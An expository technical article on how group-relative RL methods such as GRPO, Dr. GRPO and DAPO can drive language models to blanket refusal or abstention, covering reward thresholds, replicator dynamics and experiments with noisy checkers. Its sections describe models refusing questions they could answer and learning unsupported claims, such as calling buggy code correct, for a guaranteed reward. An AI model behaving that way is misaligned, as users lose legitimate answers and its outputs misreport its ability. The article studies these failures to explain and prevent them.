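# Collapse to blanket refusal and other safe defaults in group-relative reinforcement learning

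## How group-relative training works and what counts as a safe default

Collapse to a safe default is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a language model comes to give one low-risk response, such as "I don't know" or a refusal, to nearly every prompt, including prompts it could have answered well. It can happen when developers sample several responses to the same prompt, score them, and train the model towards those that score above the group's average. If most responses in a group are heavily penalised mistakes, a response with no useful content will score above that average and be reinforced.

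### Policies, rewards and groups

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and generates a response by sampling tokens one at a time from these probabilities. The model is therefore called a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ given the model's adjustable weights $\theta$. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-reward responses more likely. The model learns only from the responses it samples, not from worked solutions, so training cannot directly strengthen a response that the policy never produces.

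Most rewards for language models come from two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which ones people prefer. The reward is that model's score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker determines the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of check: checking correctness, such as by matching a mathematical answer against a known solution; running code against tests; and enforcing constraints, which include output formats and refusals to answer. A reward model may therefore score refusals highly, or a checker may reward them directly.

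Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, began as a way to save memory. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and credits a response with whatever it earns above that prediction. GRPO has no such network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt (64 in the original experiments) and uses their average reward as the yardstick. The advantage of response $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

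$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Apart from some refinements, the update moves the weights in the direction $\sum_i \hat A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. This makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The main refinement is clipping, which limits how much the objective can increase when the policy moves further on the same batch of samples.

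The advantages within a group always sum to zero, so whenever the rewards differ, training reinforces at least one response, even if every response in the group was poor.

### Three variants

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticized two divisions in GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (group normalization) gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dividing each response's contribution by its length favours short responses among the good ones and long responses among the bad. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions and uses $r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)$ as the advantage.

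RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the *other* $G-1$ responses. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the resulting advantage equals Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, which is 1.14 for every response in a group of eight. Such a constant rarely matters, because AdamW, the usual optimizer, effectively cancels a uniform rescaling of the reward when the objective has no regularization term, as Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*. RLOO and Dr. GRPO can then count as one method, "mean only".

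DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation but changes which groups enter the update. A group is homogeneous if all its responses earn the same reward. Its advantages are then all zero, so the model learns nothing from it. DAPO discards homogeneous groups and samples more until the batch is full. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates all three methods to the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO removes the groups in which it is zero.

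Abstention complicates DAPO's filter. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) states the rule as requiring at least one correct and at least one incorrect response in each group. When responses can only be right or wrong, this is the same as requiring unequal rewards. When a model can also abstain, the two requirements can differ. A group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer has unequal rewards and so carries a signal, but the literal rule would discard it because it has no correct answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which studies collapse under penalties for errors, defines the filter by equal rewards, which is the sensible reading when there are three outcomes.

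### The KL anchor and the entropy bonus

Two optional terms in the objective are meant to keep a policy from moving too far or narrowing too much. The KL anchor is a penalty on the policy's distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training started:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

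KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$. Many later runs use zero, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the usual reason, which is that a learned reward model is reliable only near the kind of responses it was trained on, so in RLHF a policy that moves far from them may earn reward for nonsense. A rule-based checker doesn't have this limitation, and dropping the penalty saves memory and computing time. Of the ten group-based methods that Fontana and colleagues tabulate, five have no regularizer.

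The entropy bonus pays the policy for spreading its probability over many responses:

$$+\eta\,H(\pi_\theta) = -\eta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The sum is zero when a single response has all the probability and largest when all responses are equally likely. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so implementations usually compute the entropy token by token.

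### Paying for "I don't know"

The simplest checker gives a correct answer 1 and everything else 0. Abstaining then scores the same as being wrong, so any guess with some chance of success has a higher expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination, the confident statement of plausible falsehoods, persists because of this scoring rule. Developers select models by their benchmark scores, and of the ten prominent benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on 4,326 short factual questions. Although o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, it was wrong more than three quarters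 of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

The remedy that they recommend is an old one from human exams, a deduction for wrong answers. It gives a three-way reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains,}\\ -\lambda & \text{if the answer is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the model has a chance $q$ of being right. An attempt then earns on average

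$$q\cdot 1 + (1-q)(-\lambda) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda,$$

and abstaining earns 0. Attempting is the better choice exactly when $(1+\lambda)q > \lambda$, that is, when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a pattern recognizer should decline to classify. With no penalty the threshold is 0 and guessing always pays. A penalty of 1 puts it at one half, 2 at two thirds, 3 at three quarters and 9 at nine tenths. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the three-quarters threshold; its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

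Kalai and colleagues also want the question itself to state the penalty, so that a model can guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best for every penalty, because how often it should abstain depends on the penalty's size.

Their proposal is about how to grade a model that already exists. Che and colleagues point to a growing line of work that uses the same rule as a training reward, and this use creates the problem. Grading a finished model only produces a score, but training changes the model after each batch, and the changed model generates the next batch of responses.

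Always abstaining can outscore even leading models when errors are penalized. Kalai and colleagues put the same 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and told them how abstentions and errors would count. At error penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, lower than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

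Abstention under this rule is the standard example of a safe response, meaning one whose reward is certain or nearly certain regardless of the model's ability. An attempt is a response that tries the task and is worth something only if it succeeds. The answer rate is the probability that the model attempts a given prompt. Refusing and abstaining are the safe responses of most interest in language models, but the definition also covers a fixed guess with a dependable reward, a maze square where nothing bad happens, and a claim too vague for any checker to fault. These responses all have dependable rewards, but they can differ greatly in how easily a model carries them over from one prompt to another, so applying a result about mazes to refusals requires a separate argument.

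### A group of eight

Suppose $\lambda = 2$ and, of eight responses to one question, two are correct, three are abstentions and three are wrong. The rewards add up to $2 + 0 - 6 = -4$, so the mean is $-0.5$. Correct responses are 1.5 above the mean, abstentions are 0.5 above it and wrong responses are 1.5 below it. The variance is therefore $(2\times 2.25 + 3\times 0.25 + 3\times 2.25)/8 = 1.5$, and the standard deviation is about 1.22.

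| Response | Number | Reward | GRPO advantage | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1 | +1.22 | +1.50 | +1.71 |
| Abstention | 3 | 0 | +0.41 | +0.50 | +0.57 |
| Wrong | 3 | −2 | −1.22 | −1.50 | −1.71 |

All three methods reinforce abstaining, even though its reward was zero. DAPO would keep the group because the rewards within it differ, and it would assign the same advantages as GRPO.

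GRPO's advantages depend on the relative gaps between rewards, not on which outcome receives zero. Kalai and colleagues note that penalizing an error by $\lambda$ is equivalent to giving an abstention a reward of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and an error a reward of zero. In this example, the rewards would become 1, 2/3 and 0. The advantages would be identical, because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. Avoiding negative rewards therefore does nothing to discourage abstention if the relative gaps stay the same.

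In this group the push towards abstaining is also correct, because only two of the five attempts succeeded, and that 40 percent rate is well below the two thirds required when $\lambda = 2$. In general, if a share $a$ of the group attempts the question and a share $\hat q$ of those attempts succeeds, the group's mean reward is $a[(1+\lambda)\hat q - \lambda]$, and an abstention scores above that mean exactly when $\hat q$ is below Chow's threshold. If four of the five attempts had been right, the mean would have been $+0.25$ and the advantage of abstaining about $-0.26$.

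But $\hat q$ is the success rate in the sample, which may differ from the true chance $q$. Suppose the model is right 75 percent of the time, so that answering is the better policy at $\lambda = 2$, and five of the eight responses are attempts. The push goes against abstaining only if at least four attempts succeed, and in about 37 percent of such groups three or fewer do. Che and colleagues show that these mistakes average out with mean-only advantages, so the expected push has the same sign as the expected payoff of answering. Dividing by the standard deviation can make the signs differ. Even a correct push on one hard question changes weights that the model also uses for easy ones.

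Original GRPO also distorts the update by dividing by response length. If an abstention takes 5 tokens and a correct solution takes 500, each token of the abstention gets a weight of $0.41/5 \approx 0.08$ and each token of the solution gets $1.22/500 \approx 0.002$. The difference matters most at the first token, where a model often commits to trying or declining. The division magnifies negative advantages as much as positive ones, so it does not by itself favour abstention. It speeds up the policy's movement towards or away from abstention, depending on the sign of the abstentions' advantage. Dr. GRPO does not divide by length.

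### What counts as collapse

Training has collapsed to the safe response when it ends with an answer rate near zero, even on prompts where attempting an answer would earn more reward. The definition includes this second condition because a model with a low answer rate may be behaving exactly as its developers intended.

Justified abstention, the intended behaviour, means that the model declines questions on which its chance of being right is below the threshold and answers the rest. To distinguish this from collapse, an experimenter has to know how well the model would have done on the questions it declined, but there are no answers to grade. Che and colleagues solve this with a forced-answer test. They block the abstention option, sample 256 answers per question, and count a question as within the model's ability only if a conservative statistical lower bound on its success rate exceeds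 Chow's threshold. In their small-model runs, forced answers to questions that the trained policy had stopped answering were still right at least 94 percent of the time, so a lack of knowledge could not explain the abstentions.

"Advantage collapse" refers to a loss of training signal and is distinct from collapse to blanket refusal, which is a change in the model's behaviour. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use the term for homogeneous groups, in which all advantages vanish and the prompt contributes no gradient. They measure it as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards do not vary, and found rates of 28 to 45 percent when training models on mathematics. Their rewards depended only on whether the answer was right, with no option to abstain. A model that solves every problem has an advantage collapse rate of 100 percent even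 though it answers every question. A model that abstains on everything also produces only homogeneous groups, so the two phenomena occur together at the end of a collapsed run.

Entropy collapse happens when the policy concentrates on a few ways of responding and stops exploring others. It can happen even in a model that attempts every request, if it produces nearly the same solution each time. A model that declines every request may still have fairly high token entropy if it varies the wording of its refusals. Entropy is therefore a poor way to detect refusal unless it is measured for the choice between attempting and declining separately from the choice of words.

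Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that a model should answer, often comes from fine-tuning on examples of refusals, which the model imitates too broadly. This process does not compare responses with each other, so group-relative advantages play no part in it. The result can look the same as over-refusal caused by reinforcement learning. Measuring the answer rate before reinforcement learning starts separates the two, because only a drop from that level can be attributed to reinforcement learning. The rate can already be low at that point. When Che and colleagues offered an abstention option to a 7-billion-parameter model before any of their training, it answered only 51 percent of the questions it was able to answer, compared with 91 percent without the option.

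A model that refuses everything because every prompt is beyond its ability is a hard case for the definition. Let $\lambda = 2$, and let the model have at most a 30 percent chance of answering any prompt in the set correctly. Its best attempt earns $3 \times 0.3 - 2 = -1.1$ on average, so blanket refusal is the best policy available and rightly does not count as collapse under the definition. In the training log, mean reward climbs from below zero towards zero as the answer rate falls, but a collapsing run can produce the same curve, so only the forced-answer test can distinguish the two cases.

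Whether refusal counts as collapse also depends on the penalty and the prompts. If $\lambda$ is lowered to 0.25, the threshold drops to 0.2, so a prompt with a 30 percent chance of success is now worth attempting, and continued refusal there is collapse. If $\lambda$ stays at 2 and the same model can reliably name the capital of France but refuses to, it has collapsed on that question, even though every refusal in its training set was sound.

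If training has damaged the model so badly that its forced answers are now wrong too, the definition still counts its refusals as justified, because attempting an answer no longer earns more reward than refusing. To detect this damage, an experimenter has to run the forced-answer test on the starting model as well and compare the results.

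## When the safe response wins: payoffs and replicator dynamics

Whether training favours the safe response depends first on which option earns more reward on average. A few lines of algebra are enough to solve the simplest case, which has one prompt and two options.

### One prompt, two options

Let $x$ be the answer rate on the prompt, so that the policy gives the safe response with probability $1-x$. Attempts earn $u_A$ on average and the safe response earns $u_S$. The payoff gap is $\Delta = u_A - u_S$, and the policy's average reward is $\bar u = u_S + x\Delta$. Measured from that average, the two payoffs are

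$$u_A-\bar u=(1-x)\Delta,\qquad u_S-\bar u=-x\Delta.$$

In a very large group, these would be the mean-only advantages. If $\Delta$ is negative, attempts score below the average and the safe response scores above it.

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, has a standard equation for this kind of competition. In the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff above the population's average:

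$$\dot x = x\,(u_A-\bar u)= x(1-x)\Delta.$$

The dot stands for the rate of change over training time. The "population" is a single model's probability distribution over its options, and the group mean serves as the population average.

GRPO's own update differs slightly from this equation. To see how, write the answer rate in terms of its log-odds, $z=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is closer to what a network's outputs control. A small change in $z$ changes $x$ by $x(1-x)$ times as much, so the average reward rises with $z$ at the rate $x(1-x)\Delta$. Ordinary gradient ascent moves $z$ at that rate, which gives

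$$\dot z = x(1-x)\Delta,\qquad \dot x = x(1-x)\,\dot z = x^2(1-x)^2\Delta.$$

Natural policy gradient measures a step by how far it shifts the policy's probabilities, whatever the change in $z$. For a choice between two options, this amounts to dividing the gradient by $x(1-x)$, a quantity called the Fisher information. What remains is $\dot z=\Delta$, and therefore $\dot x = x(1-x)\Delta$, the replicator equation. (If each option has its own logit, as in a softmax, ordinary gradient ascent runs twice as fast and is otherwise the same.)

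Both versions stand still at $x=0$ and $x=1$, and both move in the same direction everywhere in between. They differ in speed, above all near the ends. With $\Delta=-0.65$ and the same learning rate, the answer rate changes as follows:

| Answer rate | Replicator equation | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.16 | −0.041 |
| 0.1 | −0.059 | −0.0053 |
| 0.01 | −0.0064 | −0.00006 |

Falling from 50 percent to 1 percent takes about 7 units of time under the replicator equation and about 166 under the ordinary gradient.

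*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) traces the slowness to this extra factor of probability, which keeps updates toward a rare option small even when it has become the better one. The paper illustrates this with a coin-matching game in which the learner wins by matching an opponent who plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the ordinary gradient has made tails rare, and it brings tails back so slowly that the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grows with the length of the game. A replicator-type learner keeps that shortfall nearly constant.

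Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe how bad options can at first lower the probability of the best one when the policy is near a poor choice. This cannot happen with only two options. In one simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a badly initialized policy stayed near a poor option for about eight million iterations.

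### The sign of the gap decides

If the payoffs stay fixed, the sign of $\Delta$ alone determines whether the answer rate rises or falls, because both equations multiply $\Delta$ by a positive number for any $x$ strictly between 0 and 1. The answer rate climbs towards 1 if $\Delta$ is positive and falls towards 0 if it is negative, even in a model that starts out attempting the prompt 99 percent of the time. The starting rate affects only how long this takes.

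The same holds for more than two options. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that gradient ascent on a softmax over fixed policies concentrates probability on the policy with the highest average reward. They also tested a language model with refusal as one of the options, fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to respond about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". On questions with a certain label, Alice answers and Bob refuses. In five runs, reinforcement learning on those questions, with a reward only for correct answers, raised the probability of Alice to nearly 1 and accuracy from 40 to 63 percent. Refusal began about as likely as answering but almost disappeared because it earned no reward, so it has no inherent advantage.

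This result also means that the simple theory cannot explain collapse, defined earlier as the safe response taking over where attempting has the higher payoff. With one prompt, two options and fixed payoffs, the safe response wins only where its own payoff is higher, so blanket refusal is the correct result of a harsh reward. Collapse can occur only if payoffs shift during training, several prompts share weights, or advantages misstate the payoff gap. Developers still need to know where the simple boundary lies, because rewards set on the wrong side of it make blanket refusal the best policy.

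### The same comparison inside a group

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the boundary from the groups that GRPO samples. Let the safe response pay $b$ for certain, and let an attempt pay $r$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. (This $p$ is the chance of success written $q$ earlier.) In a group of $n$ responses, of which $k$ are safe, the expected mean-only advantages are

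$$A_{\text{safe}}=\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b).$$

Whenever $b$ exceeds $pr$, the safe response therefore has a higher average advantage than the other response in every group that contains both. The group's make-up changes the size of these averages but not their signs.

Averaged over all the groups the policy might produce, the total push on the log-odds of attempting is $(n-1)\,x(1-x)\,(pr-b)$. This is the ordinary gradient from before, with $\Delta=pr-b$, multiplied by a constant. The factor $x(1-x)$ is half the chance that two sampled responses differ in kind. When nearly every response is of one kind, two responses rarely differ, so the push shrinks.

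Abstention under an error penalty fits the same form. Raising each of the three rewards by $\lambda$ leaves the advantages unchanged. Abstaining then pays $b=\lambda$, a correct answer pays $r=1+\lambda$, and a wrong one pays nothing. The condition $pr>b$ becomes

$$p(1+\lambda)>\lambda,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda<\lambda^*=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is Chow's rule again, solved for the penalty instead of the probability. A model that is right 70 percent of the time has a critical penalty of $0.7/0.3\approx 2.33$. At $\lambda=1$, answering is worth $2\times0.7-1=0.4$ on average, so training should push the model to answer. At $\lambda=4.5$, answering is worth $5.5\times0.7-4.5=-0.65$ on average, so training should push the model to abstain. In a group of eight with three abstentions and five attempts, at $\lambda=4.5$, each abstention has an expected advantage of $\tfrac58\times0.65\approx0.41$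 and each attempt has an expected advantage of about $-0.24$.

The critical penalty more than doubles, from 9 to 19, when a model's accuracy rises from 90 to 95 percent. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore make answering score better than refusing under a penalty that previously favored refusal.

A failed attempt may receive a nonzero reward $f$, in which case attempting has the higher expected reward when $p(r-f)>b-f$. This form suits refusals scored by a learned reward model. Suppose such a model gives 1 to a good answer, 0.5 to a polite refusal and −2 to an answer it rates as harmful or botched. Answering then has the higher expected reward only if the policy avoids the bad outcome more than $2.5/3$ of the time, or about 83 percent. A moderate score for refusing and a very low one for failing are enough to create a preference for refusal, even if no one intended it.

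### The test in seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the ratio $pr/b$, with $p$ measured before reinforcement learning, predicts the outcome of training. Attempts should persist if the ratio is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. They trained models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, using groups of eight responses and mean-only advantages. The safe response is abstention in only one of the seven conditions and an unsupported claim in the other six.

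Four conditions use Datalog, a simple logic-programming language. Each problem lists some facts, some if-then rules and a goal, and asks whether the goal follows. The model can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow, and a checker can confirm the list. The experimenters deliberately gave "derivable" a reward of 0.6 even without a valid proof. When the goal does not follow, the safe response is therefore to answer "derivable" falsely for a guaranteed reward, and the attempt is to answer "underivable" with a list that may contain mistakes. All four conditions used the same 3-billion-parameter model. It was trained on problems with proofs two or three levels deep, either directly or after "sharpening", an earlier round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid proofs and lists and so raised $p$.

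Two more conditions used Python functions, half of them correct and half with a planted bug. The answer "correct" always received a reward of 0.3, while "buggy" was rewarded only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. This imitates a real problem with rewards based on tests. Tests can reveal a bug but can't prove that there is none, so these rewards also go to the answer "correct" for every buggy program that passes the tests.

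The seventh condition is the closest to refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, worked on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and its prompt allowed it to reply "I don't know" if it was unsure. The rewards were the usual 1, 0 and $-\lambda$. The model was right on 70.1 percent of the problems it answered, so the critical penalty is 2.34.

A run "survived" if, at the end, the model still gave the attempt's verdict on at least 60 percent of the relevant held-out problems, and "collapsed" if it did so on at most 20 percent. For each condition, the table gives the closest ratio below the boundary where every run collapsed, the closest ratio above it where every run survived, and the number of runs (seeds) at each ratio.

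| Condition | $p$ before training | All collapse at $pr/b$ | All survive at $pr/b$ | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2 and 4 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1 and 1 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1 and 2 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 | 3 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
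| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| GSM8K abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2 and 1 |

No run that started above 1 ended collapsed. Of the 26 such runs that were not controls, 23 survived and three, all code runs, were still undecided when training stopped. Nine of the 26 started between 1.07 and 1.10, close enough to the boundary to be a serious test, and all nine survived.

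The same payoffs can be safe for one model and make a slightly weaker one collapse. With $r/b=1.39$, the depth-3 Datalog model starts at a ratio of 0.92, and all three of its runs collapsed. The sharpened version starts at 1.07 with the same payoffs, and none of its three runs collapsed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $p$, because sharpening also trains the model on problems where "derivable" is the right answer.

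Below 1, the prediction is less reliable. All four depth-2 runs at 0.95 survived, as did one of two at 0.93 and the single GSM8K run at 0.94, because the models' success rates rose during training. A control with fixed payoffs is a better test. It replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts, valid or not, with probability equal to the starting success rate. All nine lottery runs below 1 collapsed and both runs above it survived, as the sign of $\Delta$ predicts.

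The ratio also doesn't predict how the model's behavior changes during training. On code at a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model's rate of calling buggy programs buggy fell from 66 percent to zero, then rose to 39 percent by step 100. It fell because training on the correct programs made the model more likely to answer "correct" for every program. If the run had been stopped at step 40, it would have been recorded as a collapse, on the side of the boundary where none was predicted.

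Eight of the thirteen bracket ends in the table come from a single seed, as does every code result. This matters near the boundary, where runs that differed only in their seed sometimes ended differently. The code brackets are also wide, from 0.95 to 2. The experiments therefore support any exact threshold less strongly than they support the general claim that a ratio comfortably above 1 protects attempts.

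For abstention in particular, the evidence comes from six runs of one small model:

| Penalty | $\lambda$ | $pr/b$ | Seeds | Held-out problems on which the model abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda^*/4$ | 0.59 | 1.90 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| $0.8\lambda^*$ | 1.9 | 1.07 | 1 | 3% |
| $1.25\lambda^*$ | 2.9 | 0.94 | 1 | 6% |
| $4\lambda^*$ | 9.4 | 0.78 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

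The bracket of 0.78 to 0.94 corresponds to penalties between 2.9 and 9.4, a range of more than a factor of three. For abstention, the ratio equals $p(1+\lambda)/\lambda$, which never falls below $p$ however harsh the penalty, so a large change in the penalty can change the ratio only slightly. The experiments don't show where in that range this model would have collapsed to abstention.

At the harshest penalty, the model also abstained on every problem that it had solved in all eight samples before training. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. Some of these problems may have been below 90 percent, since a problem with an 80 percent chance would be solved in all eight samples about a sixth of the time, but it would be surprising if all of them were. Some of this abstention was therefore probably collapse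 in the strict sense, on problems where answering still had the higher expected reward, and a theory that treats each prompt separately cannot explain it.

### "Rate or Fate?": when the checker makes mistakes

The same sign rule appears in *Rate or Fate?*, where Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied how many mistakes a checker can make before training teaches a model to be wrong instead of right. Their analysis covers correct and incorrect solutions, with no option to abstain, but a safe response can take the place of the incorrect ones.

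Each prompt can be modeled as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. A language model can produce an enormous number of different texts for one prompt, but most of them follow one of a small number of recurring approaches, called modes. Each mode is one arm of the bandit. Some modes lead to correct solutions and the rest do not. Sampling a response amounts to pulling an arm, and GRPO shifts probability towards the arms that score above the average.

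The checker pays 1 or 0. It accepts a correct solution with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and an incorrect one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference,

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR},$$

is Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that might as well toss a coin, and it is negative for a checker that accepts wrong solutions more often than right ones.

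Correct solutions earn TPR on average and incorrect ones earn FPR, so $J$ is simply the payoff gap between them. If $w$ is the probability of an incorrect solution, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ the standard deviation of the reward, then in the case of one correct and one incorrect mode

$$\dot w=-\frac{\eta J}{\sigma(w)}\,\bigl[w(1-w)\bigr]^2.$$

This is the ordinary-gradient equation with $\Delta=J$, divided by GRPO's standard deviation. In the limit of very large groups, the standard deviation is a single positive number, so dividing by it cannot change the direction of learning. Incorrect solutions die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, their share does not change on average. The title refers to the fact that, as long as $J$ stays positive, the checker's mistakes change the rate of learning but not its fate. For example, a checker that accepts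 90 percent of correct programs and 40 percent of incorrect ones has $J=0.5$, so it slows training without misdirecting it. One that accepts 50 percent of correct programs and 60 percent of incorrect ones drives the model towards incorrect programs, whatever its initial skill.

Bottman and Oblomkov point out that their threshold is this law with the safe payoff in place of the false-positive rate. If a successful attempt has a payoff of 1, the average payoff is $p$ for attempts and $b$ for the safe response. Then $p-b$ is the equivalent of $J$, and the safe response wins when $p-b$ is negative.

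### Winner takes all

With several correct modes, the bandit model yields a second result. Let $y_i$ be mode $i$'s share of the probability on correct solutions. Under an informative checker, Rad and colleagues find that

$$\dot y_i=\kappa\,y_i\Bigl(y_i-\sum_j y_j^2\Bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ is positive and depends on $w$. Suppose that there are two correct modes, with shares of 60 and 40 percent. The sum of squares is $0.36+0.16=0.52$, so the first mode grows and the second shrinks, although the checker pays both the same. In the long run, the correct mode that started out most common takes everything. Among incorrect modes the effect runs the other way, and their shares even out as they disappear.

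This happens because the ordinary gradient has an extra factor of probability, which pushes common options harder than rare ones. Under the plain replicator equation, two equally rewarded options that start at a ratio of 60 to 40 would stay there. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in their own setting, the ratio between two equally rewarded options keeps moving in favour of the one that started ahead, as it does under the ordinary gradient.

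This could matter for refusal when a reward treats refusing and helping as equally good. Suppose that, on a borderline request, a stock refusal and a helpful answer both earn full reward, while a careless answer earns nothing. The model gives the stock refusal 30 percent of the time and helps 60 percent of the time, split evenly among ten different ways of helping. Help is twice as common overall, but the refusal is the most common single response, and in the bandit model it gains on each of the others. This result depends on treating the ten ways of helping as separate arms. A real network might first choose between helping and refusing, and then help would have the advantage because its total probability is larger. The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* measure accuracy, so they do not show which of these accounts is right.

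### Experiments with a deliberately faulty checker

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with standard GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight and no KL anchor. They ran real unit tests, then randomly flipped some verdicts to produce chosen error rates. They ran each setting with five seeds for 1,410 training steps. The table gives accuracy on 594 validation problems, graded without the added errors. The starting model solved 12.8 percent of them.

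| $J$ | Incorrect solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of $J$ throughout. The version of the paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning adds a test with PPO, which does not compare responses within groups. A 7-billion-parameter model started at about 24 percent on GSM8K and reached 63 to 64 percent when $J$ was positive. It stayed at 21 to 22 percent when $J$ was near zero and fell to 1 to 3 percent when $J$ was negative. The sign rule therefore also holds outside group-relative training, and it should hold for any method that reinforces above-average responses.

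The "rate, not fate" half of the claim has weaker support. After 1,410 steps, the runs with $J=0.3$ were still well short of the run with a perfect checker. They may have been moving more slowly toward the same accuracy or approaching a lower limit. In their January preprint, Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end.

The bandit model correctly predicted that the run with negative $J$ would get worse, but not how fast. In the equation, speed is proportional to the size of $J$, so a value of −0.1 should cause a gentle decline. Instead, the trained model lost almost all its ability in the same number of steps that training with a perfect checker took to add eight points. The preprint partly explains this by suggesting that a deteriorating model may write longer responses, which the software cuts off and scores zero. These extra rejections of potentially correct work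 would lower $J$ further.

### What the model assumes

Treating responses as a fixed set of recurring modes suits refusals well, since models tend to decline in a few stock phrases, but it suits attempts less well. In the bandit model, training only moves probability among approaches the policy already has, so the policy cannot get better at carrying out an approach or learn a new one from related problems. Each prompt also has its own set of arms, so training on one prompt cannot affect another.

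The large-group limit removes chance. With eight responses, a lucky or unlucky batch can push the update in the direction opposite to the sign of $J$. The preprint compares this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. These fluctuations shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the group size. In small groups, dividing by the standard deviation can also distort payoffs, a problem that doesn't show up in the large-group limit.

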